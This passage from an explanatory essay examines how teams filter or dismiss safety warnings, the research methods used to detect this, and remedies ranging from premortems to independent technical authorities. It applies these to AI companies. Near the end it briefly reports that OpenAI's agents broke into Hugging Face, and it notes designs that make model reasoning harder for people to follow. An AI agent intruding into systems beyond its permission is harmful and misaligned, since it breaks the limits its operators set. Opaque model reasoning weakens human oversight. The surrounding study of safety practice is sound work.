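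Kroll and colleagues could reply that attention is limited and that speculation about the future provides no feedback, so researchers could be wrong for years without finding out. That is a serious objection to spending most of the money on distant dangers, but it doesn't justify rejecting the question. In the earlier fault-report example, a team that started with odds of zero could never raise its estimate, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

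Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether the two sides could share the problem by treating today's biased algorithms and a future loss of control as points on one continuum, along which people have less and less power over decisions that affect them. A study of how officials come to defer to a biased tool would then also be evidence about how people might hand over more important decisions.

Many sociotechnical researchers may already be open to this. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, respondents generally rated human extinction as a high but not imminent risk, and those from different fields did not differ significantly in how serious they thought it was. However, each group was small, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference, and a conference on both safety and ethics probably attracts the more open-minded members of each field.

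## How can one tell a filter from a sound judgement?

Bo and colleagues' survey found that researchers in different fields value different methods, but it could not show which field was right. The same difficulty arises when a team sets a warning aside. To show that a shared mental model filtered the warning, an investigator has to establish what the team believed, that this belief led them to set the warning aside, and that the warning deserved more weight than it got. Most available methods are designed to find out what people believe, and they are much less useful for showing what the belief caused or how much weight the warning deserved.

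### Drawing what causes what

A causal map is a diagram of someone's beliefs about causes. Each concept is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first affects the second. In *Structure of decision* (1976), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and colleagues used such maps to represent political leaders' stated beliefs about a problem. The maps may omit beliefs that people leave unstated because they are embarrassing or seem too obvious to mention.

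*Comparative Causal Mapping and CMAP3 Software in Qualitative Studies* (Laukkanen, 2012) describes two main ways to collect data for causal maps. In an interview, people explain the problem in their own words, and the researcher decides which expressions mean the same thing. In the structured version, everyone picks ten or twelve concepts from a prepared list of about 50 and says which ones affect which. This makes the maps easy to compare, but a danger that the researcher left off the list can't appear on anybody's map.

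The number of links people report also depends on how researchers ask about them. Laukkanen cites a 2004 study by Hodgkinson, Maule and Brown, in which people reported about five times as many links when they compared concepts pair by pair as when they drew the arrows freehand. Twelve concepts allow 132 possible arrows (12 × 11), and someone who works through them all will probably agree to a few they had never thought about. An arrow is therefore better evidence of a real belief if the person drew it unprompted, but a missing arrow is better evidence that the person sees no link if the researcher asked about it.

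In this invented example, a company's product team and customer support team each draw six links among the same eight concepts about its chatbot.

| Link | Product team | Support team |
|---|---|---|
| Training on users' ratings → flattery | Yes | Yes |
| Flattery → users' approval | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional dependence → harm to users | Yes | Yes |
| Users' approval → daily use | Yes | No |
| Factual errors → lower approval | Yes | No |
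| Factual errors → harm to users | Yes | No |
| Flattery → emotional dependence | No | Yes |
| Loneliness → daily use | No | Yes |
| Loneliness → emotional dependence | No | Yes |

The teams share three of the nine distinct links. The support team's map links training to flattery, flattery to dependence, and dependence to harm. On the product team's map, the chain from training goes through flattery and approval to daily use, and ends there. The product team knows that dependence can hurt people, but without the link from flattery to dependence, it has no reason to connect a change in training with that harm. If a customer became dependent on the chatbot, the team would probably attribute it to the customer's own troubles. Adding either of the loneliness links to its map would still not connect training with harm.

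The overlap figure doesn't show any of this. Suppose the product team replaced its link from flattery to approval with one from flattery to dependence. The overlap would still be three links out of nine, but both teams could see the hazard. Two teams with identical maps would overlap perfectly, but both would miss the hazard if their maps lacked the link from flattery to dependence. The product team may also be right to leave that link out, because the map can't show whether flattery makes people dependent.

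Septer, Dijkstra and Stokman developed a way to find the links in people's mental models that contribute most to differences in their attitudes. They mapped what 94 employees thought a merger would do to various goals, and combined the effects along all the paths in each map. The totals correlated strongly with the employees' attitudes to the merger. The method would be useful to two teams that disagree about a launch. But an employee who already dislikes a merger may also add negative links to justify the dislike.

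### How much do members of a team need to agree?

Similarity ratings are quicker to collect than causal maps. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, used them to study 71 combat teams in the Singapore army ten weeks after the teams formed. Each soldier was given 14 statements about the team's tasks, such as "The team is highly effective" and "Team members understand the battlefield situation", and rated how closely related the two statements in each of the 91 possible pairs were. The soldiers then rated another 91 pairs about how team members got on with one another.

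The program Pathfinder turned each soldier's ratings into a network. It kept a direct link between two statements only if there was no shorter route through other statements. For example, if the distance is 1 from A to B, 3 from B to C, and 5 from A to C, the program drops the direct link from A to C because the route through B is only 4 long. It then compared two soldiers' networks by dividing the number of links they shared by the number of distinct links in the two networks combined, as in the chatbot example.

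Members of the same team had an average overlap of only 0.20, so an overlap of one third would have been high for these soldiers, although figures from different kinds of map aren't strictly comparable. Teams whose members had more similar networks for their tasks did somewhat better in field exercises three weeks later (a correlation of 0.29). Lim and Klein measured accuracy by how closely a team's networks resembled those of three experienced captains, and accuracy correlated more strongly with performance (0.42).

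This measure of accuracy works less well for studying filtering, because the experts may have the same blind spot as everyone else. Kasper's engineers would probably have scored well against the company's own senior designers. The ratings also show only that people think two things are related, not which one they think causes the other. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, a meta-analysis of 23 studies, found that results in this field depend on how researchers measure the models.

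### Interviews built on an expert diagram

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the mental-models interview to find out what the public needs to know about a risk. According to *Mental Models Interviews* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001), they first draw a diagram of everything experts think affects the risk. They then get people to talk about it as much as possible, while introducing as few of the experts' ideas and terms as they can. Later, they use a questionnaire to estimate how common each belief is in a larger group.

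Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* describes two studies. In one, people assumed that radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, would contaminate their homes for a long time, although the problem is easy to fix. Someone who believes the contamination will last has little reason to test for radon. The other study looked at why farmers in Kenya rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses that could have reduced food poisoning. The experts had not known that consumers didn't want dipped chicken because they feared the chemicals. Anyone who had assumed that the expert diagram was correct and complete would have concluded that the farmers were ignorant.

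A researcher could study filtering by reversing the usual roles, building the diagram from what operators, users and outside scientists know and then interviewing the engineers. The interviewer would wait until the end to ask about any danger on the diagram that an engineer had not mentioned. If the engineer recognises it immediately, they knew about it but did not think of it. If they explain why it isn't serious, they have considered it and given it little weight. The method may make engineers look more alert than they are at work, since an interview gives them more time to think than a review meeting does.

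Experts may also disagree about what belongs in the diagram, which is a harder problem. The two groups of scientists who studied nuclear fires would have drawn different diagrams, and so would AI researchers who disagree about whether people could lose control of AI systems. For contested subjects, *Informing public perceptions about climate change* (Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, 2017) recommends consulting experts with opposing views and keeping their answers confidential, so that the experts can depart from their institutions' norms.

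That gives a fairer picture of the disagreement but doesn't settle it. A researcher could draw a separate diagram for each camp and compare the team's beliefs with all of them. If the team lacks a link that every camp includes, it probably has a gap in its knowledge. If only one camp includes the link, the team may simply have taken the other side.

### Comparing accidents with problems that someone caught

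Unlike causal maps, which start from concepts, a repertory grid starts from events and brings out the distinctions people make between them. Cowley, Denyer and Kutsch (2019), in *Perceptions of Process safety*, used the method with 55 people at three oil, gas and petrochemical sites run by one company. They asked each person to choose six events: two accidents, two near misses in which a hazard had escaped control without serious consequences, and two problems that someone had caught before a hazard escaped control.

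The interviewer laid out cards for three of the six events and asked how two were alike, and different from the third, in the way people had spotted and responded to them. One answer was that the early warning signs had been easy to see. The interviewer wrote down each answer and its opposite, then had the person score all six events on a four-point scale between them. They repeated this with other sets of three cards until the person ran out of ideas, on average after two or three.

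A grid can suggest what is missing from a team's way of thinking. If engineers often sort events by whether people followed the procedure, but never by whether an operator had complained beforehand, complaints probably play little part in how they judge danger. But interpreting the answers takes a lot of judgement. Two pairs of researchers separately sorted them into categories and at first agreed on only 40%. After discussion they agreed on 85% and discarded the rest.

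Cowley and colleagues' interviewees thought that learning from incidents and understanding risk influenced process safety more than following procedures did. They also thought that work pressure and deference to hierarchy mattered, so they did not attribute process safety entirely to what people understood. Asking about problems that someone had caught gave the researchers a comparison that accident inquiries usually lack. But the interviewees already knew how each event had ended, and they couldn't choose a warning that nobody had noticed.

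### Watching people work and reading their files

An observer in the workplace can see what people do with a warning before anybody knows whether it was right. Cowley and colleagues describe how researchers from Berkeley studied US Navy ships in the 1980s. Over three years, the researchers joined the ships for five to ten days at a time and took turns observing each activity so that no finding depended on one person's impressions. They noticed that when work got busy, authority passed from senior officers to the people with the relevant skills, which an organisation chart would not have shown.

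Serious warnings are rare, though, so an observer could spend a week on a ship without seeing one. People may also take more care when a stranger is watching. The Berkeley group also chose organisations that were good at avoiding accidents. Without a comparison group of less reliable ones, it is hard to know which habits kept them safe.

Documents cover much longer periods, as Eden's work on nuclear planning showed, and those written before an accident could not have been influenced by its outcome. But their writers may have been careful about what they put on paper. *The 6D effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a written warning makes a company more likely to be liable in court if something goes wrong, so companies often avoid discussing risks by e-mail. If a company's files never mention a danger, its staff may have missed it or may have known not to write it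 down. Laukkanen adds that verbatim minutes of meetings, which early causal-mapping studies relied on, are increasingly rare.

### Changing only the source of a warning

An experiment is a better way to test whether specialists give a warning the right weight. A researcher takes old fault reports whose outcomes are known and removes the names. Every specialist reads the same reports, but for each report the researcher tells a random half that it came from an engineer and the rest that it came from an operator. Each specialist then estimates the chance that the fault was serious. Because both halves read the same words, any difference between their average estimates beyond what chance would produce must come from the label. The researcher could also test the effect of format by presenting the same findings as a table of figures or as a summary of interviews.

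Specialists who rate the same report differently depending on who they think wrote it may still be right. Suppose they put the chance that the report is serious at 40% when they think an engineer wrote it and 15% when they think an operator did. If the company's records show that 40% of engineers' reports of this kind and 15% of operators' turned out to be serious, the specialists have judged their sources accurately. If the figure was 30% for both, they trust engineers too much and operators too little.

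Companies tend to investigate the reports they believe and close the others, so they often don't know how many of the dismissed warnings were justified. To estimate this, a company would have to investigate a random sample of the dismissed reports. Even if it checked 50 and found no serious faults, as many as about 6% of all dismissed reports could still describe one. That rate might be acceptable if the faults would only stop a pump, but not if they could cause an explosion at a refinery.

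Specialists in the experiment may also hide their doubts about operators if they guess its purpose, and they may judge differently under a real deadline. The experiment needs known outcomes, which do not exist for dangers such as human extinction. Researchers could still find out whether people discount evidence about extinction because of its source, but not whether they are right to do so.

### What happens when investigators know the ending

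The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff used a similar design in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), but varied whether people knew the outcome. Participants read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different outcome had happened: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. He told a fifth group nothing about the outcome. All five groups then judged how likely each of the four outcomes had been.

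Being told an outcome made people think it had been more likely and changed which facts in the account seemed relevant to them. They were mostly unaware of this, so they overestimated what they would have known without being told. This is called hindsight bias. *I knew it all along* describes a later experiment by Fischhoff in which the bias persisted even when people knew about it and were told to avoid it.

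FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 study and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, involved 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of those who did not. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), suggested that the original experiment is hard to replicate.

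The wider evidence is stronger than these three attempts suggest. The review *Hindsight bias* (2012) counts more than 800 papers, on topics including labour disputes and medical diagnosis. Pooled results from 95 studies give an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to depend on the task and the people.

For an accident investigator, the most important effect of hindsight may be that it changes what seems relevant. Someone who knows that an O-ring destroyed Challenger will pick out the memos about O-rings from thousands about other parts. To check whether a warning stood out, an investigator could give engineers who don't know the case a file of warnings about several parts, with the names removed, and ask which part they would worry about most. If few pick the one that failed, the original staff may have had less reason to act than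 the inquiry assumed. This would not work for Challenger, which most engineers would recognise, but it could for less famous accidents.

### The warnings that staff were right to dismiss

Hiding the outcome doesn't solve the problem Perrow raised, which is that inquiries study only the systems that failed. Suppose a company receives 1,000 warnings over several years, ten of which concern real dangers.

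| | Real danger | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff acted on it | 6 | 94 |
| Staff dismissed it | 4 | 896 |

Of the 900 warnings that staff dismissed, four were about real dangers that could lead to accidents. An inquiry will find those four in the files and rightly say that staff ignored warnings. No inquiry will examine the other 896, which staff were right to dismiss.

Now suppose that all four missed warnings came from people outside the team's specialty. Whether this is evidence of filtering depends on how many false alarms outsiders raised. If outsiders sent 950 of the 1,000 warnings, the team's own specialists sent the other 50, and each group sent five real ones, then one in 190 outsider warnings was real, compared with one in ten from specialists. A team with no other way to tell good warnings from bad would be sensible to check the specialists' warnings first. If the numbers were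 reversed, the team would be neglecting its best source. An inquiry that looked only at the four missed warnings could not distinguish these situations.

### Belief, money or fear?

Even when staff were wrong to dismiss a warning, their mental model may not be the reason. Different explanations should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Shared mental model | Staff underrate the same kind of warning in an anonymous test about another company's product, where they have nothing to gain |
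| Commercial pressure | Staff privately rate the danger as high, but act on it only when a delay would be cheap |
| Fear | Staff report dangers anonymously that they don't mention under their own names |
| Concealment | Internal documents describe the danger, but the versions for outsiders leave it out |
| Weak evidence | Independent engineers who don't know the outcome also rate the danger as low, and checks on similar dismissed warnings find few real ones |

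Several of these may be true at once. According to the company's investigation, GM's engineers sincerely thought a stalling car was not a safety problem. But GM staff also kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin.

Belief and commercial pressure are the hardest explanations to separate, because pressure can change what people sincerely believe. An engineer who has spent years defending a launch schedule may underrate a warning even in an anonymous test about another company. The test would show that the belief is sincere, but not where it came from. Changes in incentives can help separate the two explanations. BP's Texas City refinery completed fewer of its process safety tasks on time after BP removed them from the bonus formula. Employees' understanding of explosions probably didn't change that year, so the drop suggests that money had been influencing what they did.

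The easiest way to detect fear is to compare anonymous answers with signed ones, but this only works if staff trust that the anonymous answers can't be traced to them. In a team of six, a manager could probably guess who wrote what. A large gap between the two sets of answers is therefore good evidence of fear, but if the answers match, people may still be too afraid to be honest in either set.

### What to ask inside an AI company

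Kovarik, in *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how an AI company could take a risk that every one of its employees opposes. It might hire people who rarely object, lose its dissenters one at a time, or keep knowledge of the risk within a single team. Kovarik thinks that this could happen without anyone planning it. One reader replied with questions for people who have worked at such companies, including these about keeping risk information in compartments:

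- How long has the average member of the risk team worked on it?
- How often do people on teams that deal with risk talk to people outside those teams about what their work implies?
- How often do they soften their assessments or recommendations for people outside?

The answers would need a baseline. An OpenAI employee wrote in the same discussion that the company had roughly doubled in size every year, so at least half of its staff at any time had joined within the past year. A short average stay on the risk team would therefore mean little unless other teams kept their members longer. The question about softening is more revealing, but people may not notice that they do it, or may call it being concise. Investigators could check by comparing a team's first draft with what senior managers received, which is how the Commission found that the warning about cold had dropped out of NASA's briefings.

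The reader also asked how often employees seriously disagreed with the company's direction but kept quiet, and how many of those who spoke up were still there two years later. These questions are better suited to detecting fear. If many employees disagreed in silence, the company would have lost their warnings even though the employees' mental models were sound.

The OpenAI employee did not think it took a taboo to explain why colleagues left such disagreements unresolved, because for most people a job is just a job. The employee also said that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join the company, and that others leave because they feel sidelined. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, interviews with current staff would miss the people most likely to have noticed a filter. Researchers would need to interview former employees and people who turned down jobs,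 while allowing for the possibility that those who left unhappy may remember the company unkindly.

Kovarik also noted that if a study finds no sign that a company hires for compliance or isolates its risk team, a critic can always suggest that the company does so in a less obvious way. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand which findings would count against the suspicion. For example, a risk team is probably not isolated if its members stay as long as other employees and its reports reach senior managers unchanged.

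Outsiders have reconstructed most of what they know about OpenAI's sycophantic update from the company's own account and from interviews with employees. The studies described here that used causal maps, similarity ratings, repertory grids and observation took place elsewhere, among employees facing a merger, soldiers, oil and gas workers, and naval crews. The mental-models interviews were with members of the public. AI companies may have used some of these methods without publishing the results.

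AI companies would also be good places to try the experiment with relabelled warnings. A refinery may run for decades without an explosion, but an AI company releases new versions often and sometimes learns within days that one has gone wrong. If OpenAI has kept its expert testers' comments from before each release, it could check how often their unease proved justified. It could then show the same comments to people who approve launches, describing them to some as testers' impressions and to others as the results of a formal evaluation.

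## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

A company that ran that experiment and found that its managers undervalued testers' impressions would still need a remedy. Researchers have tested several possible remedies, but hardly ever by counting accidents, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a remedy halves a refinery's yearly chance of an explosion, from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,700 years of refinery operation with the remedy and as many without it. That means following 940 refineries for ten years, about seven times as many as the United States has.

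Deaths after surgery are common enough for a study to measure whether training reduces them. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily et al., 2010) compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained surgical teams to brief one another and speak up about problems with 34 that had not yet done so. Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. The result is encouraging, but the hospitals were not randomly assigned, and because the training combined several practices, the study doesn't show which of them helped.

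Researchers have measured less direct outcomes for the remedies that organisations usually propose against filtering. The table is ordered roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Remedy | Best evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Helping groups pool their facts | Many laboratory experiments | Facts mentioned, correct choices |
| Dissent | A meta-analysis and later experiments | Quality of decisions and solutions |
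| Imagining that a project has failed | A few experiments, one with engineers | Reasons listed, confidence, quality of risks found |
| Analysing the whole system for hazards | Comparisons with older methods | Hazards found |
| Confidential reporting | Decades of use in aviation | Reports received |
| Written answers and an independent authority | Case histories | What happened to particular objections |

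### Getting a group to use what its members know

In a hidden-profile experiment, the researchers know the right answer, so they can see whether a technique helps groups find it. Telling people to be thorough is not enough. Stasser, Taylor and Hanna asked some groups to go through the facts before anyone stated a preference. These groups discussed more facts, but everybody already knew most of the additional ones.

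It works better to tell a group who knows what. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (1995), Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum had groups of three solve a murder mystery in which each member held extra clues about one suspect. Groups brought up more of these clues when the researchers told them which member knew most about each suspect.

The question a group is asked also matters. Hollingshead (1996), in *The Rank-Order Effect in Group Decision Making*, found that groups meeting face to face picked the best option more often when they had to rank all the options than when they only had to choose one. Beyer and colleagues had found something similar with individual managers, who perceived more when encouraged to name several problems. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt showed that people who learned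 the others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that followed.

An engineering team could apply all this before a review by having each specialist write down the relevant facts without a recommendation. The chair would then circulate the lists with a note of who knows most about what. This would mainly take time, and not much of it. But pooling facts only helps if somebody at the review has the missing one, so it would have done little for the nuclear planners, who had no fire specialists to ask.

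### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Groups also do better at hidden profiles if their members disagree at the start. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, found that this was true even when nobody in the group had favoured the right option.

When everyone agrees, a manager can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Schwenk (1990), in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, combined the results of laboratory experiments and found that people made better decisions when an expert's recommendation came with a critique than when it came alone.

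An appointed critic seems to help a group less than someone who really disagrees. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) compared a genuine dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate. Groups produced more and better solutions with the dissenter. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Perhaps people don't feel they need to answer somebody who is only playing a part.

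These results are compatible because Schwenk compared having a devil's advocate with having no criticism at all. A devil's advocate is worth having if nobody objects, but a company with an engineer who already objects, as Roger Boisjoly did, would do better to listen to him than to appoint a substitute. Disagreement also has a social drawback. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied and less eager to continue working together.

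### Imagining that the project has failed

A premortem asks everyone on a team to dissent for a short time. In psychologist Gary Klein's 2007 version, the leader asks the team to imagine that its project has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every possible reason for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They read the reasons out one at a time, and the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

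The research on premortems is thin, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, and people often misquote it. The usual claim of a 30% improvement comes from Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), who found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they thought it might. They did not assess the quality of the reasons, and extra reasons help a team only if they are useful. Klein's article reported this as a 30% increase in the ability to identify reasons correctly, and a health-care paper, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, repeats it as a gain in accuracy.

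Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and measured their confidence in it. A premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's pros and cons, or only its cons. After the students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. It is hard to say whether the larger drop was good, since losing confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than the students thought.

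Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to testing engineering judgement. According to Collins, they divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a real project's plan. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both original and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at finding the serious risks that the real project had missed.

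Army cadets who used premortems in timed field exercises committed fewer fouls than cadets who used the standard military method, and took no longer to plan, although only 52 cadets took part. A premortem takes about as long as a meeting, so this is enough evidence to justify trying one. Its main weakness is that people can only imagine failures their mental models allow for. A team of blast engineers would probably have imagined a bomb that missed, or an unexpectedly strong building, long before a fire.

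### Looking for hazards in the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who served on the Baker panel, developed a method that depends less on what happens to come to mind. It is called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), and Leveson set out the theory behind it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of everyone and everything that controls the system, including operators, managers and regulators. For each instruction that a controller can give, they ask what would happen if:

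- the controller failed to give it when it was necessary
- the controller gave it when it was unsafe
- it came too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stopped too soon or continued for too long

Analysts then ask why a controller might make such a mistake, and especially whether its picture of the system could be wrong. For example, an analyst studying OpenAI's launch process might have asked whether users' ratings could mislead managers about a model that flatters users.

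Researchers usually test STPA by comparing the hazards it finds with those found by older methods. According to Leveson, teams using different methods analysed the same nuclear plant control system for the Electric Power Research Institute, and only the STPA team found the sequence of events behind a real incident there. That is impressive, but it is one case, and people who developed or teach the method have reported many of the comparisons. Finding more hazards also improves safety only if someone acts on them.

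### Reports, replies and the right to say no

Workers often come across a hazard before any analyst thinks of it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board, because the crew had descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but no one told TWA's pilots.

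NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976. Its staff remove the names from each report, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Pilots, controllers and others have sent in well over a million reports. This shows that people will report their own mistakes if it is safe to do so, but it doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but airlines have also introduced better instruments and training. As with BP's leak figures, a rise in reports may only reflect better reporting.

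A report achieves little if nobody has to respond to it. The Challenger commission found no reply to Leon Ray's memos about the booster joints, and Rodney Rocha never got an answer to his question about inspecting Columbia. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure in which a panel reviews an employee's written objection and a senior manager replies in writing. The manager has to give a reason, which others can check later. The reason may still be a bad one, and there seems to be no evidence that such procedures reduce accidents.

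The board that investigated the Columbia accident wanted people who raised objections to have power as well as get an answer. It recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, so that its engineers would not depend for money on a programme with a schedule to meet. Under this arrangement, Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint six times.

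NASA set up such an authority before the shuttle flew again in 2005, and gave individual engineers the final say over particular technical subjects. By 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it had moved most of this power to the engineering departments of its regional centres. The engineers were still outside the programmes' chain of command, but they were less independent than the board had proposed.

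That summer NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off parts of the fuel tank. They put their objections in writing. Griffin, the head of the agency, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor did not try to stop the flight, for the same reason. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But he knew who objected and why, whereas in 1986 the programme manager in Houston had never heard about the argument over the O-rings.

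NASA lost no more shuttle crews before it retired the fleet in 2011. This is only weak evidence that its reforms worked, because the shuttle flew only 22 more times. It had failed on two of its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68% chance of completing another 22 without a loss.

### What it costs to listen to more warnings

If these remedies succeed, an organisation will have more warnings to investigate, most of them false alarms. The invented company in the previous section received 1,000 warnings, ten of them real. Its staff investigated 100 and found six real dangers. Suppose they have 500 working days for this, or five for each of those 100 warnings. A new reporting system then leads them to investigate 350 warnings, including nine of the ten real ones.

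With no extra staff, each warning now gets about 1.4 days. If staff recognise a real danger only half the time in such a short investigation, they will find four or five, fewer than before. To keep spending five days on each warning, the company would need another 1,250 working days, or more than 400 for each of the three additional dangers. A refinery could easily justify that much extra work to prevent explosions, but not to prevent worn bearings.

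Weakening a shared mental model also makes coordination harder, because people who share one can work together without explaining everything. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined 65 studies and found that teams with better shared knowledge coordinated and performed better. This may be partly because success helps a team agree. But they counted knowing who knows what as shared knowledge, as well as having similar mental models. A team can therefore keep much of the benefit if its members agree on who does what but hold different ideas about what could go wrong.

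### Whose culture is it?

Managers often present changes of this kind as building a "safety culture". In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey argues that people who use this phrase tend to reduce culture to the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, often those with the least authority, and leave out unequal power and conflicting interests. Managers who think this way may also believe they can engineer a culture to order, although Kroll and colleagues warn that nobody can install one like a component.

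BP's Texas City refinery fits this criticism well. It pushed workers to follow the rules, but this could not replace the money the plant needed for repairs.

The objection is weaker against remedies that change what people are allowed to do. An engineer who can refuse a waiver has gained power, even if nobody's attitudes change. The hospital study also suggests that organisations can deliberately change how junior and senior staff talk to each other, and that this may save lives. Silbey's point is most useful as a test of proposed reforms. A reform that requires no change from the people who set the budget and the schedule probably won't help with warnings that those people have reasons to ignore.

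### What AI companies have put in writing

AI companies have promised few of these remedies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower for risk culture. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, partly for planning regular safety drills and interviews in which engineers describe early signs of risk. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and seven scored 10% or lower for having a body that can challenge management's decisions. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

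These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has published. xAI scored 50% for risk culture partly because it wrote in its framework that it might survey employees. A company that already listened to its engineers could score zero if it left this out of its framework. But written commitments give employees and regulators something to hold a company to. Stelling and colleagues found that a company that adopted the best existing commitment on each governance criterion would score 75%. The median was 20%, so most companies could promise much more by copying commitments that others have already made.

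Outsiders rarely check what happens in practice. In May 2026, more than 100 experts from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They found that audits of how AI organisations manage safety were not common. They also thought existing methods could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents, and called for research into why organisations had not applied them.

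### Testing whether the person in charge understands

Audits can check that a company has written a safety argument, but not that the person who approves a launch has understood it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried a method intended to make that understanding visible. Specialists write the argument for a system's safety, then check that it is consistent and rests on evidence, that its simplifications are accurate enough for the decision, and that it agrees with knowledge from other fields.

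The decision-maker then writes a personal statement about the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why people have framed it that way. They have to show that they can explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise each of these. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. If they feel uneasy without knowing why, the team has to look for the cause. This last rule might have helped the OpenAI testers who felt uneasy in April 2025.

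Four people spent 12 weeks trying the method by playing the experts and the decision-maker at RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted to use an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The team started with a safety argument Google DeepMind had published and found objections they could not answer for RobotCorp's purposes. They eventually changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence.

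The most relevant result for filtering came from the search outside the team's own field. A British government report on insider threats showed the team that its safety argument had not considered whether an AI system might influence employees or help a malicious person get access to company systems. The personal statements also led members to admit that they still didn't understand parts of an argument they had helped write.

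The trial shows that people can use the method, but not that it improves decisions. There was no comparison with a team that used an ordinary safety argument, and the method's developer supported the trial. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not run them. The work was still incomplete after 12 weeks, so it would be hard to fit into an AI company's release schedule.

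### OpenAI and the three researchers

All these remedies depend on people who are willing to object. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI 25% on encouraging staff to speak up, because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but included no commitment to protect people from retaliation. Anthropic, whose framework included that commitment, scored 90%.

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, an outside organisation OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. The researchers had also argued inside the company against new designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow.

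OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct but gives no details. A later Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of the dispute. OpenAI was investigating a leak about the design of its models and suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its inquiry. OpenAI's security staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

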